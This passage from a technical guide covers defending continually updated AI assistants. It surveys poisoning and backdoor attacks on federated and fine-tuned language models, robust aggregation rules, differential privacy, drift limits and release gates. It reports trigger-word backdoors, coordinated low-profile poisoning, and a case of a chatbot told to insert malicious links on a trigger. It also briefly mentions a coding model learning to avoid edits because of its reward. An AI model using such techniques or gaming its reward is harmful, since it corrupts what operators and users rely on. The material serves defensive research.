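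Egan and colleagues designed a method for unknown traits. One teacher writes several different kinds of data, and the team trains a separate adapter on each. The adapters learn different skills, but a trait of the teacher should appear in all of them to about the same degree. The method therefore looks for a direction in the weights along which the adapters agree. In simplified form, it scores each direction by

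$$\frac{\text{average movement across the adapters}}{\text{variance of that movement}}.$$

Suppose the adapters move 5 units on average along a skill, with a variance of 4, and 1 unit along the trait, with a variance of 0.01. The skill scores 1.25 and the trait scores 100, even though the adapters move only a fifth as far along the trait.

The team then amplified the direction it had found. At high strength, a model with a hidden animal preference began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" A reviewer could notice this without knowing what to look for. Subtracting the direction at normal strength removed the preference and left performance on the tasks largely intact.

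The shop could try this by training a separate adapter on each subject in a week's conversations, such as returns, deliveries and warranties. It would then exaggerate what the adapters share and give a manager 50 of the resulting answers to read, which would take 25 minutes at 30 seconds each. If the assistant offered refunds to people who asked about opening hours, the manager would know to hold back the update. However, the method always finds some shared direction, and in a shop it might only be a polite tone. Egan and colleagues tested the method on animal preferences in one 7-billion-weight model with rank-8 adapters. They leave backdoors to future work, because a behaviour that depends on a trigger may not appear equally in every kind of data.

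## Combining updates from many users without trusting each one

Operators can review training data only if they can read it. A phone keyboard learns from private messages, which its maker shouldn't see. The maker can still train on these messages through federated learning, which keeps the data on users' devices and sends only changes to the model to a server. Since no reviewer sees the examples and some devices may belong to attackers, the server has to combine the changes so that no single participant can control the result.

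### How federated learning works

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The server picks some devices at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each device trains its copy on its own data.
3. The devices send their new weights back.
4. The server averages the weights and starts the next round from the result.

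If device $k$ has $n_k$ examples and ends up with weights $w_k$, and the selected devices have $n$ examples in total, the new model is

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w_k.$$

Averaging works because every device starts the round from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition models produced a bad model when the two had started from different random weights, but a model better than either when they had started from the same weights.

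Banks or hospitals can train a shared language model in the same way, generally by exchanging adapters instead of full sets of weights.

### Why averaging fails and what can replace it

Suppose five phones each propose a change to the same weight. Four honest phones propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a hostile one proposes 50. The average is

$$\frac{0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 50}{5} = 10.8,$$

almost ten times the largest honest value. An attacker who knows the other values can produce any average at all. Sending −19, for example, makes it −3. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one hostile participant can do this to any weighted average that includes its update. Several other rules resist the attack.

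| Rule | What the server does | Result for the five phones | Hostile share it tolerates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the middle value of each weight separately | 1.0 | Below half |
| Trimmed mean | Drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values of each weight, then averages the rest | 1.03 | Up to the share dropped at each end, which must be below half |
| Krum | Picks the update closest to its nearest neighbours | 1.0 | $f$ out of $n$ participants, if $2f + 2 < n$ |
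| Geometric median | Finds the point with the smallest total distance to all updates | 1.0 | Below half |
| Norm clipping, here with a limit of 2 | Shrinks any update longer than the limit, then averages | 1.2 | No proven share |

Krum, the rule Blanchard and colleagues propose, assumes that at most $f$ participants are hostile. The server scores each update by summing its squared distances to the $n - f - 2$ updates nearest to it, then uses the update with the lowest score. With five phones and $f = 1$, Krum compares each value with its two nearest neighbours. The honest phones score between 0.01 and 0.02, and the hostile one about 4,792. With 100 participants, Krum can tolerate up to 48 hostile ones.

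It would be simpler to pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two attackers could defeat that rule together. If one sends 1,000 alongside the four honest values, the other can send 200.8, the average of all six. The average always has the smallest total squared distance to the whole group, so the server would pick 200.8. Krum ignores distant updates, so the value of 1,000 can't help the second attacker this way.

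Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed the median and the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean works better when each participant has little data, but the server must know an upper limit on the share of hostile participants, and the proof assumes fewer extreme values among honest updates. In one experiment, ten machines trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits, and one of them used wrong labels, with 0 swapped for 9, 1 for 8, and so on. Accuracy fell from 94.3% to 77.3% with averaging, but only to 87.4% with the median and 90.7% with the trimmed mean.

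The guarantees weaken before the hostile share reaches half. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, use a known bound for the geometric median. If every honest update lies within a distance of 1 from some centre and the hostile share is $\theta$, the result lies within

$$\frac{2(1-\theta)}{1-2\theta}$$

of that centre. The limit is 2.25 when 10% are hostile, 6 when 40% are, and 51 when 49% are.

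Adding more participants doesn't remove the attackers' influence either. Yin and colleagues showed that, apart from constant factors, no rule can guarantee an error below

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}},$$

where $m$ is now the number of participants, $n$ the number of examples each one has, and $\alpha$ the hostile share. With 10,000 participants, 100 examples each and a tenth of them hostile, the first term is 0.01 and the second 0.001. Recruiting more participants shrinks only the second term unless the newcomers also lower the hostile share.

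### Honest users who look like outliers

The proofs that training succeeds under these rules generally assume that honest participants have similar data, but real users' data differs. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which about half the participants propose +1 and the rest propose −1. The average is close to 0, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return +1 or −1, which represents only one of the two groups.

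The same thing can happen to a minority. Suppose the 10% of the shop's customers who ask about product recalls would each raise some weight by 1, and the other 90% would leave it unchanged. The average change is 0.1 but the median is 0, so an assistant that used the median would learn nothing about recalls from those customers.

Karimireddy and colleagues measured how much accuracy robust aggregation rules lose when there are no attackers. They trained a digit recogniser on data in which some digits were much rarer than others and each participant held a different mix. Averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90%, the geometric median 82.60% and the coordinate-wise median 80.36%. The models trained with the three robust rules had mostly learned the two or three most common digits.

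An attacker can exploit this by copying an honest participant's update. In a second experiment, five of 25 participants copied the same person, giving that person's data six times its proper influence. Accuracy was 92.73% with averaging, 64.27% with the coordinate-wise median and 37.33% with Krum. Each copy is identical to an honest update, so no filter can single out the copies by their content.

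Karimireddy and colleagues propose putting updates into random groups, averaging within each group, and applying a robust rule to the group averages. These averages resemble each other more than individual updates do, so the rule is less likely to discard updates from unusual users. But one hostile member can corrupt a group's average. If ten of 100 participants are hostile, they can corrupt up to 20% of the averages with groups of two, and up to 50% with groups of five. Larger groups therefore help the server represent unusual users but reduce the number of attackers it can tolerate.

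### Attacks that stay within the normal range

Robust rules work best against extreme values like 50, but an attacker can send values that an honest phone might have sent. Suppose six honest phones propose 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0, and three hostile phones all propose 0.8. The median of the nine values is 0.9, and so is the trimmed mean after dropping the three highest and three lowest. If this happens every week, after a year the weight will be 5.2 lower than honest updates would have made it, even though no single proposal looked odd. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) used small coordinated changes from 20% of participants to halve an image classifier's accuracy without triggering the defences of the time.

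Attackers can hide a harmful change more easily in a longer update. An adapter for one layer can have 65,536 weights. If an attacker shifts each by 0.01, the whole update moves by $0.01 \times \sqrt{65{,}536} = 2.56$. The coordinate-wise rules examine each weight separately, so they don't measure the total shift. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the worst-case error of the median and trimmed mean exceeds the best achievable by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of weights, which is 256 for this adapter.

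Backdoors are even harder to stop. Honest users rarely have examples that contain the trigger, so their updates do little to counter the attacker's. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) presents theoretical evidence that no efficient method is likely to detect such backdoors in general.

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested norm clipping against an attacker trying to make a digit recogniser read certain people's 7s as 1s. The data came from 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round. Without clipping, an attacker can train a model with the backdoor and multiply its update by 30, so that averaging turns the shared model into roughly the attacker's own. With one attacker in every round, a clipping limit of 3 stopped the attack, but a limit of 5 did not. The limit of 3 barely reduced normal accuracy, since about 90% of honest updates were shorter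 than 2. The attack was much weaker when fewer than 1% of users were hostile.

Clipping was less effective on text. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still worked 60% to 70% of the time after clipping.

### How large the risk is in practice

Many of these experiments give attackers far more participants than they could realistically control. Google's keyboard, Gboard, uses federated learning to predict the next word and has about a billion installations. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues point out that an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of Gboard's participants.

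They tested smaller shares of hostile users and considered only attacks meant to make the whole model worse. With plain averaging, accuracy on handwriting recognition fell from 83.4% to 81.4% when 0.1% of users had poisoned data, and to 73.4% when 0.01%, or one user in 10,000, sent malicious updates directly. With robust rules, accuracy usually fell by less than one point even when 1% of users were hostile. Clipping protected the model as well as more elaborate methods did, and limiting how much data each user could contribute was highly effective against poisoned data.

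Krum is a poor choice for such systems because it keeps one update and discards the rest. In a test with 1,000 participants, it reached 46.9% accuracy on image recognition, compared with 86.6% for averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues reported in 2021 that Gboard, Apple's Siri and the other deployed systems they examined all used plain averaging. Their results support using plain averaging against general sabotage, but the researchers did not test backdoors.

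### Attacks on shared language models

Recent work on language models is less reassuring because it shows that an attack can succeed without any hostile participants. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) spread poisoned examples among ten honest participants who were training adapters for 7-billion-weight models. The backdoor worked at least 92% of the time when 10% of the examples were poisoned, and more than 70% of the time when 2% were. The trigger could be an ordinary word such as "Firstly".

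Zhao and colleagues also show how such examples could reach a chatbot provider. A user told ChatGPT to add a malicious link whenever a question contained words like "Firstly", and it complied. If the provider later trained on that conversation, the model could learn to add the link to answers to such questions even without the instruction.

Krum and a newer defence, FreqFed, kept the backdoor's success rate near zero when fewer than half the participants had poisoned data, but both failed above half. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from FreqFed with no more than 40% of participants hostile. In one attack on Llama 2, a trigger produced negative answers 92% of the time with averaging and 94% with FreqFed. Honest participants had more varied data in this experiment than in Zhao and colleagues' main tests, which may explain part of the difference.

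Chen and colleagues found that the hostile updates resembled each other more than the honest ones did, because all the attackers were teaching the same backdoor. A defence that removes outliers can therefore remove honest participants and keep the attackers. FedGraph instead links updates that point in nearly the same direction and examines the pattern of links. This reduced the attack's success rate on Llama 2 to zero. Most attacks that aimed at harmful answers, negative answers or refusals succeeded less than 10% of the time, though a few still worked 10% to 21% of the time. Attacks that made models mislabel the sentiment of a text still succeeded 29% to 50% of the time, but the trigger no longer made much difference, since the rates without it were about as high. FedGraph could mistake the shop's customers for attackers if they had the same genuine complaint, because their updates would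 also be similar.

Another approach is to test what an adapter does. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied organisations that exchange adapters directly, without a central server. One attacker among 16 participants trained its adapter to refuse any request containing a secret word. Averaging spread the backdoor until some honest participants' models refused up to 78% of such requests. The backdoor had little visible effect for the first twelve rounds, so an early check of the models' behaviour could easily have missed it.

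Their defence, CHORUS, has each recipient run two tests. In the first, the recipient gives the adapter a prompt containing an example in which a request with an odd word is refused, then measures how often the adapter copies the refusal. Backdoored adapters do so much more readily, even when the odd word isn't the attacker's. The recipients share their scores and reject the adapter if most are too high. The second test looks for a memorised refusal by measuring how much more likely the adapter becomes to produce a phrase after seeing it in a prompt. The increase is smaller if the adapter has already memorised the phrase.

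In the main experiment, one test alone missed 10% of the attacker's adapters and the other missed 8%, but together they missed none. Across all settings, CHORUS cut the backdoor's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%, and rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. AlignIns, a 2025 method that compares the adapters' weights, rejected over a third of the honest ones and still missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. But CHORUS needs an honest majority among each participant's neighbours, and Biswas and colleagues designed it for backdoors that cause refusals, so a backdoor that grants refunds would need different tests.

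### Hiding individual updates or inspecting them

Keeping data on the device doesn't make it fully private, because an update can reveal the data that produced it. McMahan and colleagues note that in some simple language models, the changed weights show exactly which words a user typed. Secure aggregation addresses this by letting the server see only the sum of many users' updates.

One way to do it is for each pair of phones to agree on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose phones A, B and C have updates 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. A and B agree on 7, B and C on 4, and A and C on 2. The phones then send:

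- A: $0.9 + 7 + 2 = 9.9$
- B: $1.0 - 7 + 4 = -2.0$
- C: $1.1 - 4 - 2 = -4.9$

The total is 3.0, as it would be without the random numbers, but no message reveals a phone's update. Real systems do this for every weight and also have to handle phones that disconnect.

The same privacy also protects attackers. If C's update were 50, the server would see a large total but couldn't tell which phone caused it. It also couldn't take a median, because it never sees the individual values. Investigators can't trace a bad lesson to the participant who taught it, either. According to *BaFFLe* (2020), the server can't keep poisoned updates out without inspecting individual ones, so the paper's method checks the combined model instead.

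Partial solutions exist. Pillutla and colleagues compute an approximate geometric median from several secure averages, which takes three times as much communication. Each phone gives its update less weight the further that update lies from the current estimate. Phones must report their weights honestly, and Pillutla and colleagues point out that no method built only from secure averages can withstand participants who lie at that step. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SAFELearning*, reveal totals for small random groups. If 19 phones propose 1 and one proposes 50, their group's average is 3.45, which stands out from groups with averages near 1. A hostile value of 1.5 would raise the average only to 1.025, which is harder to spot.

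Special hardware could remove much of the conflict. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter. A program inside it could examine every update, apply a robust rule and release only the result. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a system for collecting statistics from phones in which the operator publishes the code of such a program and its checksum. Before a phone sends anything, it verifies that the isolated environment is running that code with acceptable settings.

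A public log of approved programs would let outsiders check later what the operator had allowed. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes logs that let operators add entries but not secretly change old ones. Such a log can't show an event that nobody entered, so the surrounding system has to guarantee that every relevant event is logged. Outsiders could then confirm that the server clipped updates at 3, but they would still need to test the resulting model.

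### What differential privacy adds

Secure aggregation hides an update from the server but puts no limit on what the update does to the model. Differential privacy limits the effect. A training method has it if, for any set of outcomes $S$ and any two groups of participants $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one person,

$$P(\text{model from } D \text{ is in } S) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P(\text{model from } D' \text{ is in } S).$$

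A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and an assistant trained without a certain customer's data has a 1% chance of learning to skip receipt checks, adding that customer's data can raise the chance to at most 1.11%. The server usually clips each update and adds random noise to the total. The guarantee often allows the chance to exceed this limit by a small amount.

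The limit applies to one participant. For $k$ participants acting together, the factor grows to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ten accounts can multiply a probability by up to 2.7 and 100 accounts by up to about 22,000, a limit too loose to be useful for most purposes.

Adding enough noise to protect privacy can make the model worse. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) found that settings strict enough to stop its backdoor also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. Sun and colleagues used much less noise, which helped weaken the backdoor that had survived a clipping limit of 5. They call this "weak" differential privacy because there is too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee. In the Reddit experiment, having each device add its own noise lowered the backdoors' success to 43–55%, which is still far too high for this to be the only defence.

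### A provider that already holds the conversations

The shop's case is simpler than Gboard's because customers' conversations already reach its servers. It can train on them without secure aggregation, so it can inspect each contribution and record who supplied it. It can also use the rules for combining updates, but only if it changes how it trains. Ordinary training mixes all 50,000 conversations, so a customer with 100 conversations has 100 times the influence of a customer with one. To limit each customer's influence, the shop would need to compute a separate update for each customer and clip it before averaging.

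Limiting the number of conversations used from each account takes fewer resources. Suppose an attacker uses one account to submit 2,000 of the week's 50,000 conversations, or 4%. If the shop uses at most five from each account and the other customers stay within the limit, the attacker's share falls to 0.01%. An attacker with 400 accounts could still reach 4% by submitting five conversations from each.

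Fake accounts undermine the percentages in the table above, because they refer to accounts, while the shop cares about people. Controlling a quarter of Gboard's participants would take 250 million phones, whereas a new shop account may need only an email address. The shop could count only accounts with a completed order, but 400 fake accounts would still cost only $1,200 if its cheapest item is $3.

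An attacker who targets one subject needs even fewer fake accounts. Suppose 40,000 customers talk to the assistant in a week and 60 of them ask about warranties. If the attacker adds 61 fake accounts that also ask about warranties, they make up only 0.15% of all accounts but a majority of those asking about that subject. Averaging clipped updates would give the fake accounts about half the influence over what the assistant learns about warranties. Taking the median over all customers would probably block the attack, but only by ignoring the 60 honest customers as well.

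Even with no fake accounts, the shop can't use robust combination to check whether the majority is teaching the assistant something good. Customers tend to reward answers that please them. Suppose nine customers' ratings each push a weight by 1 towards improper refunds, and one staff correction pushes it by 5 the other way. The average is 0.4 towards refunds and the median is 1. The median discards the staff correction as an outlier, although it is the only update that follows the shop's policy. The shop should therefore keep staff corrections separate from customers' ratings and decide separately how much they count in training.

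## Limiting how far an update may change the model

Even if the shop controls whose conversations count towards an update, the update can change its assistant too much. The shop can limit how much an update changes the assistant's weights, the probabilities of its answers, or its performance on a list of protected behaviours. Changes to the weights are the easiest to measure, but customers only notice changes in the answers.

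### Limits on the weights

Two updates that move the weights by the same distance can have very different effects, and even a rank-1 adapter can make a model broadly misaligned. The simplest rule, rejecting any update that moves the weights by more than a set distance, would therefore be less useful than knowing which weights are safe.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search for a region around the tested weights in which every model passes a given test. The region is a box that gives each weight a minimum and maximum value. Any training method can then propose an update, and software moves each weight that has left its range back to the nearest allowed value. The guarantee doesn't depend on the training data, so it holds even if an attacker wrote all the data.

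Nobody can test every model in the box, so the software calculates the range of possible outputs. Suppose a unit multiplies an input of 3 by a weight between 1.9 and 2.1. Its output lies between 5.7 and 6.3. If the next unit multiplies that by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, the result lies between 5.13 and 6.93, a range three times as wide. In a deep network the ranges can become so wide that the method has to allow almost no change to the early layers, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

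The guarantee also needs a margin because the test has a limited number of examples. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% requires a calculated worst case of at most

$$0.10 - \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 1{,}000}} \approx 0.061.$$

The team experimented on a small digit recogniser, the last layer of an image model, and classifiers built on language models' representations of text. The largest box was not the most useful, because as the search went on, it gave wide ranges to weights that hardly affect the output and kept the weights needed for the next task nearly fixed. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, searching for the largest box in which a policy stays safe on a given set of states. A box covering all the weights of a modern chatbot would probably be too small to allow much learning.

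### Limits on the outputs

The shop could instead compare the probabilities that two versions of the assistant give to each possible answer. Let $P(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ under the reference version, the fixed earlier version used for comparison, and $Q(y)$ its probability under the new version. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

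It is zero when the two versions behave identically, and its unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). Total variation distance is easier to interpret:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|.$$

Total variation is the largest difference between the reference version of a model and the new version in the probability of any outcome. Suppose the reference version turns down an improper refund 90% of the time and the new version does so 80% of the time. The total variation is 0.1, and the KL divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.2) \approx 0.037$ nats.

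A long answer has too many possible wordings for anyone to compute its total variation directly. KL divergence is more practical, because the expected divergences at each token add up to the divergence for the whole answer. Pinsker's inequality then gives a limit on total variation:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}.$$

Suppose the shop allows an average of 0.0001 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens, the total is 0.1 nats, so the total variation can be as high as $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$. If the assistant originally gave a harmful answer 0.2% of the time, that rate could rise to more than 22% under Pinsker's inequality alone. A tighter bound for the same 0.1 nats is about 10%, still fifty times the original rate.

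### How weekly limits add up

Suppose the shop compares each week's version with the previous week's and allows a total variation of at most 0.02. Total variation is a distance, so the weekly limits add up, and the limit on the total change after a year is $52 \times 0.02 = 1.04$. Since total variation can never exceed 1, the assistant could pass every weekly check and still end the year giving completely different answers.

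Such changes sometimes all go in the same direction. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Its rate of editing fell steeply until the team noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

The shop can avoid this accumulation by comparing every version with the same reference version. If each one must stay within 0.02 of the reference, the total change can't exceed 0.02, however many updates there are. However, useful changes also count toward the limit. Once the assistant has learned a new return period and a new courier's rules, there may be no room left for anything else. The shop could then retest the current version thoroughly and make it the new reference, but each reset allows another 0.02 of drift, so small losses can accumulate through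 repeated approvals. Ariq and Shahid (2026), in *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, recommend tracking the distance from both the previous version and a stable reference, along with scores on older tests.

*Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, another post in the Aether series, suggests applying the limit while the model writes. Software would add up the model's KL divergence from the tested checkpoint during each answer and switch to that checkpoint once the total passed a threshold. The learning model might then diverge mainly on the few tokens where its new knowledge matters most. The post offers this as a project idea, without an experiment.

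### Shrinking or rejecting an update

Hoy and Celik tested what happens when a limit applies to each update. Their system, STABLE, trains an adapter on each new text, then measures the damage in one of three ways before merging it:

- Accuracy drop: the fall in the share of questions about earlier texts that the model answers correctly.
- Bits increase: how much less probability per token the new version gives to its own answers than the old version gave to its own. At a limit of 0.08 bits, the new version must remain about 95% as confident.
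- KL divergence: the average difference per token between the two versions' probabilities.

If the damage exceeds the limit, the software searches for the largest factor between 0.1 and 1 by which it can multiply the adapter's weights to bring the damage within the limit. If it finds none, it rejects the update.

In each of the 12 runs, Qwen2.5-7B learned eight short texts, one after another. The first update in each run had no earlier learning to damage, so the gate checked only the other seven updates, or 84 across all runs. The table compares the final model's accuracy on all eight texts with the original model's.

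| Measure and limit | Change in average accuracy | Drift from the original, in bits per token | Updates shrunk | Updates rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy drop, 10% | +4.1 points | 1.46 | 33 | 0 |
| Accuracy drop, 7% | +5.0 points | 1.39 | 41 | 0 |
| Bits increase, 0.08 | +2.7 points | 1.35 | 50 | 0 |
| Bits increase, 0.06 | +1.8 points | 1.84 | 59 | 2 |
| KL divergence, 0.7 bits | +1.9 points | 1.56 | 15 | 9 |
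| KL divergence, 0.5 bits | −2.5 points | 1.46 | 25 | 17 |

The best result is an increase from 33.5% to 38.5%. The 40% improvement in the paper's conclusion is the sum of the gains on the eight texts. The ranking of the gates is uncertain because the accuracy on a single text typically has a standard error of about 7 points. The tables include no run without a gate, so they can't show how much forgetting the gates prevented.

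Still, tightening the KL limit from 0.7 to 0.5 bits left the model worse than it had been before learning anything. Models with very different accuracy had also drifted by similar amounts. The final model was 1.39 bits per token from the original in the best row and 1.46 in the worst. A limit on KL divergence is therefore a poor substitute for testing what the model can do.

Drift also accumulated across updates. Each checked update was limited to 0.7 bits per token, but the final model was 1.56 bits per token from the original. Even 0.7 bits is a very loose limit, since Pinsker's inequality gives no guarantee at that level for answers of five tokens or more.

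### What an average hides

A small average can also hide a complete change on one rare input. Suppose the reference version refuses a certain dangerous request 99% of the time, and an update makes the assistant comply 99% of the time whenever the request contains a secret phrase. The KL divergence on that request is

$$0.99 \ln \frac{0.99}{0.01} + 0.01 \ln \frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 4.5 \text{ nats}.$$

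If one request in a million contains the phrase, the change adds only 0.0000045 nats to the average over all requests.

Now suppose the assistant used to answer "30 days" to questions about returns 99% of the time, and correctly learns to answer "60 days" 99% of the time. The divergence on those questions is also 4.5 nats, because the formula ignores which answer is better. If 2% of customers ask about returns, this useful change adds 0.09 nats to the average, 20,000 times as much as the backdoor. A limit on the average strict enough to stop the backdoor would therefore also block the new return period and almost all other learning.

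### Checking the worst case

Ariq and Shahid's method, Certified Anchor-Based Adaptation (CABA), limits the worst-case change instead of the average. The operator keeps some past situations, called anchors, out of the training data. After training, software compares the old and new versions' probabilities on every anchor. It then tries mixtures of the old and new weights, from 0% to 100% new in steps of 5%, and adopts the largest share of new weights that keeps the KL divergence on every anchor within a limit $\epsilon$. The check doesn't require correct answers, because it only measures change. An auditor could examine its record of the limit, the versions and the anchor that changed most.

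This check establishes only what happens on the anchors. Extending it to other situations takes two assumptions. The first is that every situation the operator wants to protect lies within a distance $\rho$ of some anchor, as measured in the model's internal representation. The second is that the divergence between the two versions changes by at most $L$ per unit of that distance. The divergence in any protected situation is then at most

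$$\epsilon + L\rho.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, $L = 2$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the limit is 0.25 nats, five times the limit on the anchors.

Both assumptions are hard to meet. Suppose the protected situations fall into 1,000 small regions, and the rarest accounts for one conversation in 100,000. By Ariq and Shahid's formula, the shop would need about 990,000 randomly chosen anchors to be 95% sure of having one in every region. It could add known dangers by hand, but an attacker would choose one that isn't on the list. A backdoor is also designed to change behaviour abruptly when a phrase appears, so $L$ would be very large. The method is meant for accidental drift, and its threat model excludes an update that can detect the check.

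In the experiment, a model used phone sensor data to recognise which of six activities a person was doing. The model learned from five groups of people in turn, and only its final layer changed.

| Method | Final accuracy | Accuracy forgotten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93.04% | 1.01 points |
| Fine-tuning with some earlier examples mixed in | 93.17% | 0.85 points |
| CABA with $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 88.48% | 0.00 points |
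| No learning after the first group | 84.42% | 0.00 points |

CABA reduced forgetting by about one point but lowered accuracy by 4.56 points. With a stricter limit of 0.02, accuracy fell to 86.17%. Ariq and Shahid didn't estimate $L$ or $\rho$, so these results come from the check on at most 1,280 anchors and don't demonstrate the wider guarantee. They also didn't test a language model.

A worst-case limit would make the shop's assistant harder to correct. If one anchor is a question about returns, the limit of 0.05 nats would stop the assistant from learning the 60-day period. Ariq and Shahid say that people should authorise explicit exceptions for necessary corrections. A manager could remove that anchor when the policy changes and log the reason, because removing an anchor also changes what the check guarantees.

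### Training that protects chosen behaviours

A gate can only shrink or reject an update that training has already produced. The shop may get a better update if training itself takes account of what the assistant must keep. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Retention-Centric Framework for Continual Learning with Guaranteed Model Developmental Safety*, require a new model to be at least as good as the old one on each protected task. If $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the expected loss (a measure of error) on task $k$, the requirement for $m$ protected tasks is

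$$\mathcal{L}_k(\text{new}) \le \mathcal{L}_k(\text{old}) \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, m.$$

Training then improves the target task as far as these conditions allow. The shop could protect refusals, receipt checks and warranty advice while teaching the assistant about a new courier. Giving old tasks more weight in the training objective is less reliable, because a gain on one old task can offset a loss on another in the total. Li and colleagues found that some protected tasks could get worse even when the weight was large.

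They used the method on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to improve its recognition of overcast and then foggy weather in driving scenes without making it worse at recognizing other weather. The guarantee is statistical because training can check for losses on the protected tasks only by using examples. With five protected tasks, 10,000 examples of each and 95% confidence, one term of the error bound allows a loss of 3.3 percentage points, and a second term adds more depending on how flexible the model is.

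Refusals may need protection inside the network as well. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, start from a layer with weights $W$ and input $h$. Leaving out the layer's activation function, a small change to both alters the output by roughly

$$W\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h.$$

Restricting the weight change $\Delta W$ in one layer isn't enough, because training can still alter that layer's input $h$ by changing earlier layers. If an update is instead restricted only by limiting the input change $\Delta h$ on known harmful requests, the changed weights may still make the model respond differently to an unfamiliar harmful request.

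Their method therefore restricts both. Before fine-tuning, it records the layer's inputs while the model refuses harmful requests. During training, it removes the part of each weight change that would noticeably affect the layer's output on those inputs. It also uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, and penalises changes in the features linked to refusals.

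After ordinary fine-tuning on three harmless tasks, Llama-2-7B gave unsafe answers to an average of 52.5% of harmful requests. Both restrictions together reduced this to 10.8%, while accuracy on the tasks stayed at about 85%. When harmful examples made up half of the training data for one task, the model gave unsafe answers to 30.8% of harmful requests with the restrictions and 82.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. But Peng and colleagues found that raising the learning rate, which makes each training step larger, increased their method's rate of unsafe answers from 35% to 68%. The method reduces damage but doesn't set a limit on it. It also requires access to the model's weights and internal activity, so a shop that rents its model through an ordinary API couldn't use it.

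Another option is to let the update do some damage and repair it before release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests giving a continually learning model a small amount of character training, which teaches the values and manner its developer wants, each day before redeployment. The post models this on Composer's rapid release cycle, although Jackson and colleagues describe that cycle as including regression tests but no character training. Repeating the training would make safety work the last step before release again. Guo and colleagues' finding that a few safety examples can restore refusals makes the idea plausible, but the Aether series reports no test of it over many updates.

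Repairing visible behaviour may leave a backdoor untouched, because ordinary character training is unlikely to include the secret phrase. The repair also changes the weights, so the shop should measure the distance from the reference version after the repair, when the repaired version is ready for release. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* calls for character training robust enough that later fine-tuning can't easily override it. If developers achieve that, the shop could repair its assistant less often.

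## Testing each update before release

An update can stay within its limits and still make the assistant worse, because a divergence limit measures only how much the assistant has changed. Before customers use the new version, the shop can put it through a gate, a test with a preset pass mark, to check whether the change is an improvement.

### The procedure

A sound gate has five steps:

1. Freeze the candidate. The shop stops all training and records which weights, adapters, memory and instructions make up the new version.
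2. Draw fresh test items that nobody used to build or tune the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and a reference version on the same items, and score both.
4. Compare the scores with requirements that the shop fixed in advance: a real gain on a stated goal, and no loss beyond a margin on any protected measure.
5. Accept the update, reject it, or record the result as inconclusive.

The shop might accept an update only if it raises the share of delivery questions resolved by at least 1 percentage point, while refusals, receipt checks and warranty advice each get at most half a point worse. That half point is a non-inferiority margin, a term from drug trials for the largest acceptable loss. If the test is too small to show either a sufficient gain or an unacceptable loss, the result is inconclusive and the shop keeps the old version, as it does after a rejection.

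### Why a higher average is not enough

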